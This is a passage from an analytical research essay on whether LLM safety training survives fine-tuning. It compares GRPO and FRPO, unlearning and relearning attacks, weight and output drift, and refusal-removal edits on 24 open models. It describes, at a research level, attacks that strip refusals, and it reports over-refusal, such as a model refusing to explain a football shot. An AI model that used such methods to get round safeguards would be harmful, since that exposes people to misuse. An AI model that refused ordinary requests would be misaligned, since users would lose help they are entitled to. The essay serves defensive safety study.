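−λ · ln E[e^(−r/λ)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where a small λ gives more weight to the worst answers and a very large λ brings back ordinary GRPO. Take one model whose answers always earn 0.8, and another whose answers earn 1 four times in five and 0 otherwise. Their average reward is the same. With λ at 0.2, the first term is 0.8 for the steady model and 0.32 for the erratic one. The erratic model already gives some probability to terrible answers, and a small amount of fine-tuning can make those answers much more likely.

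Sabbaghi and colleagues trained versions of Mistral and Qwen with GRPO and with FRPO. Both methods used the same 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts and, within each model family, the same learning rate and number of passes. The two methods reached similar safety scores, but after fine-tuning on general instructions or school maths, the FRPO models refused more harmful requests than the GRPO models. GRPO had a slightly higher safety reward at the beginning of fine-tuning and fell behind as the model moved further from its starting point, so a higher start can't explain FRPO's advantage.

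The FRPO models also learned the new task, so failing to learn it doesn't explain why they stayed safe. After maths training, the Mistral model trained with FRPO scored 56.2% on the maths test, and the one trained with GRPO scored 55.5%.

They also varied beta within FRPO. A smaller beta, which lets the model move further from its reference during safety training, left a higher safety reward after later fine-tuning. They show this only as curves, without giving numbers in the text. The pattern held only for betas small enough to make a difference but large enough to keep the model helpful and its answers varied. Their explanation is that a tight penalty leaves the model too little room to find a solution whose nearby alternatives are also safe.

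So the KL penalty can change durability while the method stays the same. If two methods are compared at different betas, this effect could be mistaken for a difference between the methods. The result doesn't show what causes the effect. In the two-answer case, a smaller beta raises refusal before any attack, and that higher start alone would leave more safety at the end. Sabbaghi and colleagues also describe the reward as flatter with a smaller beta, which would mean that safety is lost more slowly. I would not extend the result to ordinary GRPO or DPO, because their explanation depends on the extra term in FRPO.

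In their main safety comparison, Sabbaghi and colleagues adjusted beta from model to model to keep the final KL within bounds, because changing λ in FRPO's formula also changes the size of the reward term. Using one beta throughout would have made the models less comparable.

A separate mathematics experiment did use a single beta, 0.0001. GRPO and FRPO (with λ set to 2) both brought a Qwen model to 73.0% on a maths test. After fine-tuning on computer code, the GRPO model scored 42.3% on maths and the FRPO model 64.5%, averaged over three runs, with equal coding ability. Choosing the best of seven λ values slightly overstates the gap, but the five other values from 0.1 to 4 also finished above 53%. The experiment measured mathematical skill, not refusal, but it shows that changing the training objective can alter how much survives fine-tuning from an identical starting score.

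### Over-refusal

A developer can raise a model's refusal rate on harmful requests by making it more reluctant to answer anything, without improving its ability to recognise harm. In an extreme case, a model that Kim and colleagues trained only on harmful prompts declined to explain how to shoot a goal in football.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for over-refusal. It has 250 safe prompts of ten types that are worded like unsafe ones, such as questions about how to kill a Python process (a running program). Another 200 prompts are unsafe counterparts with minimal edits, such as asking how to kill a person. Without the unsafe prompts, a model that complied with everything would get a perfect score.

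They sorted the answers by hand into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, where a model objects but then helps anyway. Llama 2 with its original system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 22%. With the same weights but no system prompt, it fully refused 14% and partially refused 16%. A durability study therefore has to use the same system prompt before and after the attack. It also needs a rule for counting partial refusals, because a search for stock phrases would often record them as full refusals.

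XSTest has become too easy for many newer models. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, report that Llama-3-70B answered nearly all of XSTest's safe prompts properly. They built a much larger set by having a language model write harmful requests and then rewrite each one into harmless prompts that might still trigger a refusal. Three other models voted on whether each result was harmless. OR-Bench has 80,000 such prompts, a harder subset of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused, and 600 toxic prompts for comparison. Some prompts in the main set are probably harmful (Cui and colleagues estimate up to 1.8%). I expect a higher proportion in the hard subset, since leading models refused every prompt in it.

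Across 32 models, those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more of the hard harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. A high starting refusal rate therefore often partly reflects a general reluctance to answer, and an attack has to remove more refusals from a model that refuses indiscriminately before that model looks unsafe.

The problem remains even when two models refuse harmful requests equally often. Suppose both refuse 95% of them, but model A refuses 5% of harmless requests and model B refuses 40%. We can write the log-odds of refusal as a general reluctance g, which applies to every request, plus an extra amount h if the request is harmful. For model A, g is −2.9 and h is 5.9, while for model B, g is −0.4 and h is 3.3. Model B reaches the same 95% with a much weaker response to harm.

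Both models could then undergo two kinds of further training. The first halves h and leaves g unchanged. The second leaves h unchanged but teaches the models to answer harmless requests, until each refuses only 1% of them.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused at the start | 95% | 95% |
| Harmless requests refused at the start | 5% | 40% |
| Harmful requests refused after h is halved | 50% | 78% |
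| Harmless requests refused after h is halved | 5% | 40% |
| Harmful requests refused after over-refusal falls to 1% | 78% | 22% |

After the first kind of training, model B appears far more durable, although both models lost the same fraction of their ability to recognise harm. Many of its remaining refusals come from a general reluctance to answer, which the attack did not change, and it still refuses 40% of harmless requests. After the second kind, benign fine-tuning, model A appears more durable, because this training removes the reluctance that model B relied on and model A had little of it to begin with.

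Real fine-tuning probably changes both quantities, but nobody has measured the proportions for most attacks. Researchers can detect the problem by testing both harmful and harmless requests before and after the attack. Subtracting the log-odds for harmless requests from the log-odds for harmful ones gives h. In the first case, h falls by about half in both models, from 5.9 to 2.9 for model A and from 3.3 to 1.7 for model B.

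The harmless test prompts have to be new to both models, because a model trained on them would show low over-refusal on the test however often it refuses other harmless requests. Kim and colleagues found that the publicly released models using circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful requests, had been trained on the over-refusal test XSTest. They had to retrain those models without it before comparing them.

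### Separating dose from method

To isolate the effect of dose, an experiment has to keep the method fixed and change the amount of training, as Perin and colleagues did with DPO. The comparison of GRPO and FRPO comes close to isolating the effect of the method, which requires changing the method and keeping the amount of training fixed. The base model, prompts and number of passes were the same and the starting safety was similar, but the models still lost safety at different rates. Because both methods are forms of reinforcement learning, the comparison gives little evidence about how reinforcement learning compares with SFT or DPO.

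That broader comparison needs several doses of each method. If safety training with DPO on 20,000 examples lasts as long as SFT on 60,000, the two methods may differ only in how efficiently they use data. If durability stops improving with more SFT but keeps rising well past that level with DPO, DPO provides something that more supervised training can't. Comparing the methods at a single dose can't distinguish these cases, even with carefully matched compute. Kim and colleagues varied the mixture for all three methods but did not fine-tune the resulting models. None of these studies trained SFT, DPO and reinforcement-learning models at several doses each and then tried to remove the safety training, so it remains unknown which method lasts longest for a given amount of safety training.

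## Does a model that has moved further from its base resist removal longer?

A larger safety dose, a higher learning rate and a smaller beta can all move a model further from its starting weights. If later training has to undo that movement, models that moved further should keep their safety training longer, whatever method moved them. Experiments on small image classifiers support this idea, but those on language models mostly don't. Nearly all the language model experiments concern removed knowledge rather than refusal.

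### Weight drift and output drift

Weight drift is the distance between a model's weights before and after a stage of training. If θ₀ is the list of weights before the stage and θ₁ the list after it, the usual measure is the L2 norm of the change:

‖θ₁ − θ₀‖ = √( Σᵢ (θ₁ᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)² )

The relative norm divides this by ‖θ₀‖. A per-layer norm applies the same formula to each weight matrix separately, which shows whether the change is concentrated in a few layers.

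Output drift is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, averaged over the tokens of many answers. It depends heavily on the prompts, because safety training can greatly change a model's answers to harmful requests while barely changing its answers to maths problems. A figure for output drift therefore means little unless the researcher states which prompts were used.

The two measures can disagree. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections changes many weights but no outputs. In many networks, doubling the weights leading into a neuron and halving the weights leading out of it also leaves the outputs the same, but it changes the gradients, so later training changes the model at a different speed. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) uses similar changes to show that models holding the same information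 can recover lost abilities at different rates.

A durability experiment has two drifts to report, one from safety training and one from the attack. If safety training moves a model 10 units and an attack then moves it 6, the attacked model could be anywhere from 4 to 16 units from its base, and would be about 11.7 units away if the two moves were at right angles. The attack only has to reach some set of weights at which the model complies with harmful requests, and there are probably many of these besides the base. The drift from safety training is therefore not the distance an attack has to cover.

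### Why distances are hard to compare

The same number of attack steps can move two models by different amounts. In plain gradient descent, the steps are usually larger for a model that refuses more often. Adam evens out the size of the steps but not how consistent their direction is. Over 100 steps, a weight moves about 100 times the learning rate if its gradient keeps the same sign, but typically only about 10 times the learning rate if the sign varies at random. One check researchers can use when matching models is to measure the attack's drift directly.

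Raw L2 distance also grows with model size. If every weight changes by the same amount, the distance is proportional to the square root of the number of weights. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) reports distances for models trained with and without a tenth of a dataset. The distance was 3.3 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 5.3 for one with 3 billion. The ratio is 1.6, close to the 1.7 expected from the difference in size alone.

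Dividing by the size of the original weights largely removes this problem, but it doesn't help with comparisons between dense and sparse updates. Fine-tuning is dense because it moves nearly every weight slightly, while pruning is sparse because it sets selected weights to zero and leaves the rest alone. In a model with a billion weights, moving each one by 0.00003 gives an L2 distance of about 0.95. Zeroing 3% of them gives about 110, if their typical size is 0.02. The pruned model has moved over 100 times as far, although 97% of its weights are unchanged.

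### Evidence that distance protects

Most research on this question concerns unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. A relearning attack is further training that brings the knowledge back.

The best evidence that distance matters comes from Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues' *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025). They trained a small image classifier on 50,000 photographs in ten classes, then used various unlearning methods to make it forget 500 of them. They chose unusual photographs because a model can often classify typical ones it has never seen. A model retrained from scratch without the 500 photographs classified just under half of them correctly, and further training on the remaining photographs hardly changed that. Several unlearned models also started near 50%, but the same further training raised their accuracy on the forgotten photographs to nearly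 100%.

The models that recovered in this way had barely moved from their original weights, and the more resistant ones had moved further. Siddiqui and colleagues then increased the distance deliberately. One of their methods adds random noise to every weight and retrains the model on the remaining photographs. Another adds a term to the training objective that rewards distance from the original weights. Models trained with these two methods moved the furthest and resisted relearning much better than those trained with earlier methods.

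They also tested linear mode connectivity, which measures whether accuracy collapses partway along a straight line between the old weights and the new. Resistant models tended to show this collapse, called a barrier. However, a method designed to create a barrier made a large one without moving the weights very far, and its models resisted relearning less well than those from the two distance methods. They concluded that L2 distance was the better predictor of resistance.

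Increasing the distance on purpose gives stronger evidence than a correlation, but it probably changed other things too. Noise damages what a model has learned, and retraining has to rebuild it from the remaining photographs, which is partway to retraining from scratch. That rebuilding may have caused both the resistance and the long distance. The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new photographs.

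For refusal, the closest evidence concerns output drift. In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) safety-trained two language models by several methods and tested them with prefilled answers, where the model continues from the opening words of a harmful answer. Llama-3-8B continued harmfully 54.7% of the time before the extra training, 21.0% after DPO, 7.1% after SFT and 3.4% after W-DOOR. W-DOOR, their own method, combines refusal training with training against harmful answers and gives extra weight to the words that matter most in a refusal. Output drift increased in the same order. DPO changed the model's probabilities mainly at the first few tokens of an answer, SFT changed them more and further into the answer, and W-DOOR changed them most.

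This was not a fine-tuning attack, because nobody changed the weights after safety training. The pattern also has a simpler explanation, which is that the drift partly reflects how well each model had learned to handle prefilled answers. The SFT and W-DOOR training data included harmful openings followed by refusals, and Zhao and colleagues measured the KL divergence on the training data. Resistance to one kind of attack also may not carry over to the other. TAR, which was designed to withstand fine-tuning, still continued prefilled answers harmfully 53.6% of the time.

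### Evidence that distance is not enough

Chen and colleagues tested the distance idea on language models, using a benchmark of invented biographies called TOFU. They had Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of the biographies, then attacked them with one pass of further training. They measured the knowledge that remained by extraction strength, the largest share of an answer that the model can complete exactly when given the part before it. They counted the rise in extraction strength during the attack as the amount recovered.

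Over 30 models that unlearning had not ruined, the rank correlation between L2 distance and recovery was −0.36, not the strongly negative value we would expect if distance protected models. Without the six models made with FRP, a pruning method that Chen and colleagues propose, it was −0.10. Among the larger models made without FRP, it was +0.13, so those that had moved further recovered slightly more.

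These averages for the 3-billion-parameter models are taken over three kinds of attack: training on the forgotten biographies, the remaining ones, and both.

| Unlearning method | Type of update | L2 distance | Alignment score (%) | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | dense | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.267 |
| RMU | dense | 1.5 | 0.007 | 0.284 |
| NPO | dense | 1.5 | 0.002 | 0.106 |
| Selective pruning | sparse | 191.9 | 0.941 | 0.204 |
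| FRP | sparse | 162.3 | 3.738 | 0.058 |

Selective pruning moved the model 127 times as far as NPO did (NPO is a relative of DPO that lowers the probability of unwanted answers), yet the pruned model recovered nearly twice as much. In the smaller model, the pruned version recovered less than the NPO version, 0.079 against 0.122. RMU and NPO moved the model equally far but had very different results.

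Chen and colleagues argue that which weights move matters more than how far they move. Their alternative predictor, the forget-retain alignment gap, measures whether unlearning changed the weights that the model uses most on the forgotten data. They calculate it in four steps.

1. They run 128 passages of forgotten data and 128 of retained data through the original model. For each input channel j of each layer, they record the average activation on forgotten data, f_j, and on retained data, r_j.
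2. They give each weight W_ij two importance scores: F_ij = |W_ij| · f_j / r_j for the forgotten data and R_ij = |W_ij| · r_j / f_j for the retained data. (A tiny constant in each denominator prevents division by zero.)
3. They square the amount by which unlearning changed each weight, which gives D_ij.
4. They compute the cosine similarity between F and D over all the layers together, and subtract the cosine similarity between R and D.

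In an example with two weights of equal size, the first has activations of 4 on forgotten data and 1 on retained data, and the second has the reverse. An update that changes only the first weight scores 0.998 − 0.062, or about 0.94. An update that changes both weights equally scores 0, however large it is.

The reasoning behind the score is that a weight's gradient includes the activation of its input channel. If retained data rarely activates a channel, training on that data can hardly change the weights attached to it, so an edit made there should survive. This argument weakens when the attacker also has forgotten data, which activates those channels again. Under this stronger attack, which uses both kinds of data, Chen and colleagues report a correlation of −0.78 between the score and recovery, or −0.74 without FRP.

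The correlations they report for the score, −0.85 for the smaller models and −0.71 for the larger, look too favourable. Without FRP, the scores and recoveries they publish for individual models give a rank correlation of only about −0.3 at each model size. The same calculation reproduces their L2 correlations to two decimals. Rounding creates many ties among the published scores, but breaking every tie in the score's favour strengthens the correlation only to about −0.4. The score also makes the same mistake as L2 distance in the 3-billion-parameter model, ranking selective pruning far above NPO.

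Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the score separates sparse updates from dense ones much better than it ranks dense methods. This is a serious limitation for safety training, because ordinary SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning all make dense updates.

The case against raw distance doesn't depend on the score. Chen and colleagues added random noise to Qwen2.5-14B until it had moved 404 units, close to the 443 units that FRP moved it. The noise removed almost no knowledge, so the model recovered nothing under attack. Its accuracy on questions about hazardous cyber knowledge was 56.2%, compared with 58.3% for the original. They also used each pruning method to move the 1-billion-parameter model about 120 units. The model recovered 0.144 after selective pruning and 0.049 after FRP. The FRP model was also less capable at the start and had less of the knowledge it was meant to forget, so this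 comparison matches distance but not the starting point.

The barrier measure also failed to carry over from image classifiers. Chen and colleagues found no barrier in 42 models made with FRP and the dense methods, whether or not they recovered quickly.

Any protection from distance may also depend on the attacker using a low learning rate. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that some unlearning methods delayed relearning, but only at lower learning rates, and that none prevented it once the attacker tried enough rates. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, a model unlearned with RMU looked highly durable under a weak attack, which raised its extraction strength only from 0.035 to 0.047, but doubling the learning rate raised it to 0.461.

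### Damaged models that look resistant

A badly damaged model can seem to resist an attack because it no longer works well enough to do anything harmful. The attack has to repair the model's general abilities before the harmful ones can show, and a short attack may end first. A damaged model has often also moved far from its base in weight space. A sample that includes damaged models can therefore show a link between distance and durability even if distance doesn't make safety training harder to remove.

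Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, separated this kind of resistance from real resistance. They applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B to remove hazardous biology and cyber knowledge. To measure how sensitive the model's predictions on a set of texts were to each weight, they averaged the weight's squared gradient over those texts. They calculated how much the pattern of sensitivity across weights had changed, using texts about the knowledge to remove, texts on neighbouring topics and general text.

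They gave 11 of the resulting models the same limited amount of relearning:

| Models after unlearning | Change on targeted text | Change on general text | Accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely changed (3) | up to 0.1% | under 1% | −0.002 to 0.006 |
| Changed but still working (5) | 6–8% | 0.2–2.2% | 0.059 to 0.302 |
| Collapsed (3) | 3–14% | 11–15% | 0.000 to 0.012 |

The barely changed and the collapsed models look equally resistant if we compare only how much accuracy they recovered, and both look more resistant than the five models in which unlearning had worked to some degree. The barely changed models had lost no accuracy to recover. The collapsed models had fallen to chance on the hazardous questions and had also lost much of their general ability, so the change on general text distinguishes the two groups. Across all 11 models, a larger change on targeted text went with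 more recovery (a rank correlation of 0.65), the opposite of what we would expect if moving further protected a model, but part of that correlation must come from the barely changed models.

TAR's small advantage in TamperBench raises the same concern about refusal, because the TAR model's exam score was far below the undefended model's before any attack. Hossain and colleagues traced 8 percentage points of that gap to answers in the wrong format and the rest to wrong answers. Their rule against attacks that lower a model's exam score by more than a tenth doesn't account for TAR's low starting score, because it compares the attacked model with the defended one. TAR started at about 0.18, so an attack only had to preserve a score of about 0.16.

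Damaging a model's general ability doesn't reliably make it even look resistant. Two other defences that Hossain and colleagues tested, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut Llama models' exam scores from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, yet malicious attacks still raised average harmfulness to at least 0.70. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, unlearning reduced a 3-billion-parameter model's general performance to zero, but a single pass over the retained data restored that performance and much of the forgotten knowledge. Durability studies therefore need to measure general ability before and after the attack, and to compare the pre-attack score with the model's score before safety training.

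### Drift during the attack

*RL's Razor* (2025) examined how much a model forgets of its earlier skills when it learns a new task. It concludes that forgetting depends on how far the model's outputs on the new task drift from the original model's, not on whether reinforcement learning or SFT produced the drift. Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it tends to find solutions that stay close to the original model's outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that the fit between drift and forgetting had an R² of 0.96, so drift accounted for nearly all the variation.

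In a durability experiment, the attack is the new task and refusal is the older behaviour. The finding is therefore about how far the attack moves a model, and doesn't imply that refusal lasts longer if safety training moved the model further. If the finding held for refusal, one model could lose more of its refusal than another after the same number of attack steps because the attack had moved its outputs further. Plotting refusal against output drift would then compare the models more fairly than plotting it against steps.

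The study measured old skills in moderately sized models, and it doesn't explain why drift causes forgetting. For a malicious attack, the comparison would also be nearly circular, because the new task is answering harmful requests and most of the output drift on those requests would be the loss of refusal itself. The comparison would be more informative for benign fine-tuning, where the new task and the refusals involve different prompts.

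### From removed knowledge to refusal

Some of the evidence from unlearning probably applies to refusal as well. Unlearning and safety training are both late changes to a model that already has the unwanted ability, and training on harmless data can undo both. They also share measurement problems. A damaged model can look durable in tests of either biology or refusal, and a raw L2 distance is just as hard to interpret after safety training as after unlearning.

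The argument for moving a model further from its base is harder to transfer from unlearning to refusal training. An unlearned model is safe only if the knowledge is gone, and an attacker without the original data may struggle to restore specific facts. A model that refuses still has the knowledge, so an attack only has to change whether it answers. Moving a model far from its base could therefore protect it against relearning but do little to preserve its refusals.

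The alignment score could use harmful requests in place of forgotten data and harmless requests in place of retained data, but Chen and colleagues did not try this. Harmful and harmless requests may be harder to tell apart inside a model, because a harmful request often shares most of its words and subject matter with a harmless one.

Sabbaghi and colleagues' experiments with beta come closest to testing this directly on refusal. Their models kept more of their safety when a looser penalty let them move further during training, but beta also affects the starting refusal rate and the direction the model moves in. To isolate the effect of distance, a study would need to compare models that have the same starting refusal rate, over-refusal and general ability, and differ only in how far safety training moved them. None of these studies has done so.

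## Should starting strength be held fixed, or does it belong to the method?

A high starting refusal rate may be one of the benefits of a safety-training method, so it isn't always right to compare models that start at the same rate. Whether to hold the starting rate fixed depends on what the researcher wants to know.

A researcher might want to know which method leaves the more durable model when developers use each method as they normally would. The method's total effect answers this question, and it includes any effect the method has on the starting refusal rate. Or the researcher might want to know which method's safety wears away more slowly from the same starting strength. Statisticians call this a controlled direct effect.

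### Two methods with different rates of loss

Suppose method A produces a model with a hidden refusal strength z of 4, and an attack lowers z by 0.02 per step. Method B produces a model with a z of 2, which falls by 0.01 per step.

| Attack steps | Refusal rate, method A | Refusal rate, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 88% |
| 100 | 88% | 73% |
| 200 | 50% | 50% |
| 300 | 12% | 27% |

Both models reach 50% after 200 steps, so by that measure the methods have the same total effect. But method A's model passes 88% at step 100 and falls to 50% in another 100 steps, while method B's model takes 200 steps to fall from 88% to 50%. From the same starting strength, method B lasts twice as long. Both comparisons are valid, but the first counts starting strength as part of the method's effect, while the second holds it fixed.

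A report of the total effect needs to give the length of the attack, since method A is ahead before step 200 and behind afterwards. The effect at a fixed start can depend on the start chosen, so that needs to be reported too. If method B's model could begin at z = 4 and still lose 0.01 per step, it would last 400 steps against method A's 200, a gap of 200 steps instead of 100.

A developer's choice depends on whether method B can match method A's higher starting strength by other means. If more safety data would bring method B to z = 4 without raising over-refusal or speeding up the loss of safety strength, method B is the better choice. If only method A can reach z = 4 with acceptable side effects, its higher start is a real advantage, and a comparison that removes it would undervalue method A.

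### Confounders and mediators

The safety dose affects how strongly a model refuses before the attack and may affect how quickly the refusals disappear. The method can affect both. Starting strength and speed of loss together determine how much refusal remains.

A confounder affects both which method a model receives and how much safety it keeps. For example, well-funded developers might tend to adopt new methods and also do more safety training. Their models would then keep more of their safety even if the new methods were no better than the old ones. If funding, the confounder, affects durability only through the amount of safety training, comparing models with equal amounts removes the distortion.

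Adjusting for dose is usually safe because the researcher can choose the dose before training begins. The exception is a method that works only at a large dose. The large dose is then part of normal use of the method, so a comparison at equal doses won't give the total effect.

The starting refusal rate is a result of the training, which makes it a mediator, meaning that the method changes it and it then changes the outcome. Holding it equal removes the part of the method's effect that passes through it. *Analyses of 'change scores' do not estimate causal effects in observational data* (2019) makes the same point about baselines in general, that adjusting for a baseline that is a mediator doesn't give the total effect.

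Calling the starting refusal rate a "baseline" can hide this problem. In a drug trial, researchers measure the baseline before giving patients the drug, so the drug can't have affected it. In a durability experiment, researchers measure the starting refusal rate before the attack but after the safety training. It is therefore a consequence of the method, even if they assign methods to copies of a model at random. The closest equivalent to a drug trial's baseline is the model's refusal rate before safety training.

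### How matching can create a false difference

Matching on the starting refusal rate can introduce a bias when something the researcher hasn't measured, such as the pretraining data, affects both starting strength and durability.

Suppose some base models were trained on ordinary text and others on text filtered for safety. Filtering adds 2 to the starting z and halves the speed of loss. Method A adds 2 more to the starting z than method B, but the choice of method doesn't affect the speed of loss.

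| | Ordinary text | Filtered text |
|---|---|---|
| Starting z with method A | 3 | 5 |
| Starting z with method B | 1 | 3 |
| Loss of z per step, either method | 0.02 | 0.01 |

A researcher who wants equal starts will compare method A on a model pretrained on ordinary text with method B on a model pretrained on filtered text, because both begin at z = 3. Method B's model loses z half as fast, so the researcher concludes that method B is more durable, but the whole difference comes from the pretraining data. If the researcher had applied each method equally to both kinds of base model and not matched starting strength, the average loss would have been the same for both methods.

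Base models differ widely in how often they refuse harmful requests. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) put 200 harmful requests directly to three models before and after their instruction and safety training. The base version of Qwen3.5-9B refused 97.5%, compared with 47.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and 29.5% for Ministral-3-8B. After training, the rates were 100%, 96% and 85.5%, respectively. In log-odds, the gap between Llama and Ministral after training was about 1.4, and just over half of it was present before training.

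Pretraining text can also affect durability, as Lu and colleagues found with copies of one model pretrained on different text. Starting every method from the same base model removes this source of bias, but not biases that arise during safety training.

### Lord's paradox

Researchers often estimate the effect at a fixed starting strength from models that started at different strengths. They can subtract each model's starting score from its final score and compare the changes, as the erosion measure does. Or they can fit a regression that predicts the final score from the method and the starting score. These two calculations can give different answers, which is known as Lord's paradox.

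Frederic Lord described the problem in 1967 with an imaginary study of students' weights at the start and end of a university year. One statistician saw that neither the boys' nor the girls' average weight had changed, and concluded that sex made no difference to weight gain. Another compared boys and girls who started at the same weight, found that the boys ended up heavier, and concluded that boys gained more.

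The same thing can happen with safety training. Suppose models trained with method A start at an average z of 4 and finish at 2, while models trained with method B start at 2 and finish at 0. Both groups lose 2 units, so subtraction shows no difference. Now suppose, within each group, a model that starts one unit higher finishes only half a unit higher. Among models that start at 3, those trained with method A should finish at 1.5 and those trained with method B at 0.5. The regression therefore gives method A an advantage of 1 unit.

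Both calculations have the form

advantage = (difference in final averages) − b × (difference in starting averages)

where b is how much one extra unit at the start is worth at the end. Regression estimates b from the data, here as 0.5, while subtraction always sets it to 1. The results agree only if b really is 1 or the groups start level.

Subtraction assumes that groups starting at different levels would lose equal amounts if the methods were equally durable. It also assumes that the method didn't affect the starting score, which is false for nearly all safety training. Subtraction can still give the right result, but only if b is 1. b won't be 1 if an attack lowers z faster in models that refuse more, as fine-tuning on compliant answers can.

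Regression makes several assumptions of its own:

- The starting score is accurate. Random error in it makes b look too small, so the regression removes too little of the head start. If b is really 0.8, method A's true advantage is 0.4. If a quarter of the variance in starting scores within each group is error, the regression will estimate b as 0.6 and double the advantage to 0.8.
- The fitted curve has the right shape. Refusal rates near 0% or 100% make a straight line a poor choice.
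- Nothing unmeasured affects both the starting score and the final score. The pretraining example breaks this assumption.
- The groups overlap. If every model trained with method A starts above every model trained with method B, the comparison at equal starts is an extrapolation.

Tennant, Tomova and colleagues (2023), in *Lord's 'paradox' explained*, simulated Lord's example to see how large these errors can be. They built the data so that being male added 6.0 kg to final weight at any given initial weight. In some runs they added physical activity, which depended on sex and affected both weights.

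| Conditions in the simulation | Subtraction | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weight known exactly | 0.0 kg | 6.0 kg |
| Initial weight measured once, with error | 0.0 kg | 7.8 kg |
| Average of two such measurements | 0.0 kg | 7.0 kg |
| Known exactly, with physical activity | 0.0 kg | 2.4 kg |
| Measured once, with physical activity | 0.0 kg | 5.3 kg |

The last regression result is close to the truth only because two errors partly cancelled. A calculation that modelled physical activity recovered the correct 6.0 kg, but only when initial weight was exact. With a single noisy measurement, it gave 9.1 kg.

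In a durability study, over-refusal could correspond to physical activity, since it affects refusal both before and after the attack. Adding it to an ordinary regression wouldn't fully solve the problem, because over-refusal is partly an effect of the method.

Statisticians still disagree about what Lord's example means. Lord later favoured subtraction. Judea Pearl argued that both imaginary statisticians were correct and had estimated different effects. Paul Holland and Donald Rubin held that both described the data correctly, but that any causal conclusion needs untestable assumptions. Tennant and colleagues argue that both calculations can be used to estimate the effect with the starting value held fixed, and that they are usually biased in opposite directions. They reject the view that the statisticians merely asked different questions.

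For safety training, I think Tennant and colleagues are right that erosion and regression are competing estimates of the same thing. The total effect is a separate question that requires neither calculation. If a researcher has assigned the methods fairly, the difference in refusal after the attack is enough to estimate it.

### Twenty-four released models

Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026), in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, compared how easily refusal could be removed from 24 models with public weights. Instead of further training, they edited the weights directly to suppress an internal pattern associated with refusal, focusing on cybersecurity requests. They tested the models before and after on 360 harmful prompts and grouped the results by the kind of safety training each developer had used. (PPO, in the table, is an older reinforcement-learning algorithm than GRPO.)

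| Safety training | Models | Developers | Refusal lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, alone or with another technique | 3 | Microsoft, Allen AI | median about 30 |
| PPO and DPO | 6 | Meta | about 20–25 |
| GRPO | 6 | Alibaba | 5–8 |
| Undisclosed | 2 | Mistral | under 1 |

Hadetskyi and colleagues conclude that the safety-training method is the strongest single predictor of how much refusal a model loses. This may describe the 24 models fairly, but it is weak evidence that the method causes the difference. All six GRPO models belong to Alibaba's Qwen3 family, so they also share a developer and probably much of their pretraining data. No developer in the full list of 24 models is listed under more than one kind of safety training, so we can't compare two methods within one developer's models. Tennant and colleagues note the same difficulty in Lord's example, where boys and girls probably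 ate in separate halls, so nobody could separate the effect of diet from that of sex.

The figures also vary widely within one method. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B are both listed as GRPO models, but the first lost 38.9 points and the second lost 1.4. The range of 5–8 points therefore doesn't cover every GRPO model, and these two models differ by more than the typical DPO and GRPO results do.

Pretraining is a plausible alternative explanation for some of the differences between families. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining* (2025) applied a similar removal to seven models with different safety pretraining. According to Hadetskyi and colleagues' summary, models trained only to refuse were the most fragile, and adding filtered pretraining data made them partly resistant.

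### Did the resistant models have little to lose?

Hadetskyi and colleagues used the subtraction method, measuring how many points each model's refusal rate fell, so a model that rarely refused at the start could look durable. They acknowledge that some models, such as Qwen3-0.6B, weren't really safe to begin with. Kimi K2 lost 22.8 points, and the starting rates they give for each type of harm imply that it began with an overall refusal rate of about 86%.

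Other tests give a rough idea of the starting strength of some of the remaining models. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models. Llama-3.1-8B complied at least partly with 8% of them, and Qwen3-32B, in its reasoning mode, with 38%. The Qwen model therefore had fewer refusals to lose, though it still refused most of the prompts.

If Llama-3.1-8B started at 92% and lost 20 points, which is typical for its group, its z fell by about 1.5. By this rough calculation, the same fall in z would take Qwen3-32B from 62% to about 27%, a loss of 35 points. If Qwen3-32B actually lost the 5–8 points reported for GRPO models, its low start can't explain the smaller loss, because a lower start on this part of the scale should have made the loss larger.

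Mistral-Large lost 0.0 points. *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (2025) reports that a Mistral-Large model of the same size refused only 32% of plain requests for malicious code, so its refusal rate on these requests may have had little room to fall. But a fall of 1.5 in z would still have lowered that rate by about 22 points. Llama-3.3-70B refused even fewer of them, 25%, yet Hadetskyi and colleagues rated it less resistant than Mistral-Large. Low starting rates probably made some losses look smaller, but they don't explain a loss of zero.

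These checks are only approximate, because a refusal rate depends heavily on the test. Li and colleagues found that models declined 95% of requests about violent crime but only 47% of those for specialised advice. They also found that about a tenth of refusals were implicit, with no direct statement that the model wouldn't help. Hadetskyi and colleagues searched for 31 stock patterns, which would probably miss many such refusals.

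The measured loss also depends on the test prompts. After the same edit, Kimi K2's refusal of cybersecurity requests fell by 93 points on Hadetskyi and colleagues' own prompts and by 37 on the published ones.

A better check would use the same prompts and scoring for every model. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page has individual answers from 81 models to harmful requests with no attack applied. Just over half of the 360 prompts come from the HarmBench collection. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists a HarmBench score of 0.66 out of 1 for Llama 4 Maverick, another of the 24 models, so that model probably started well below the ceiling.

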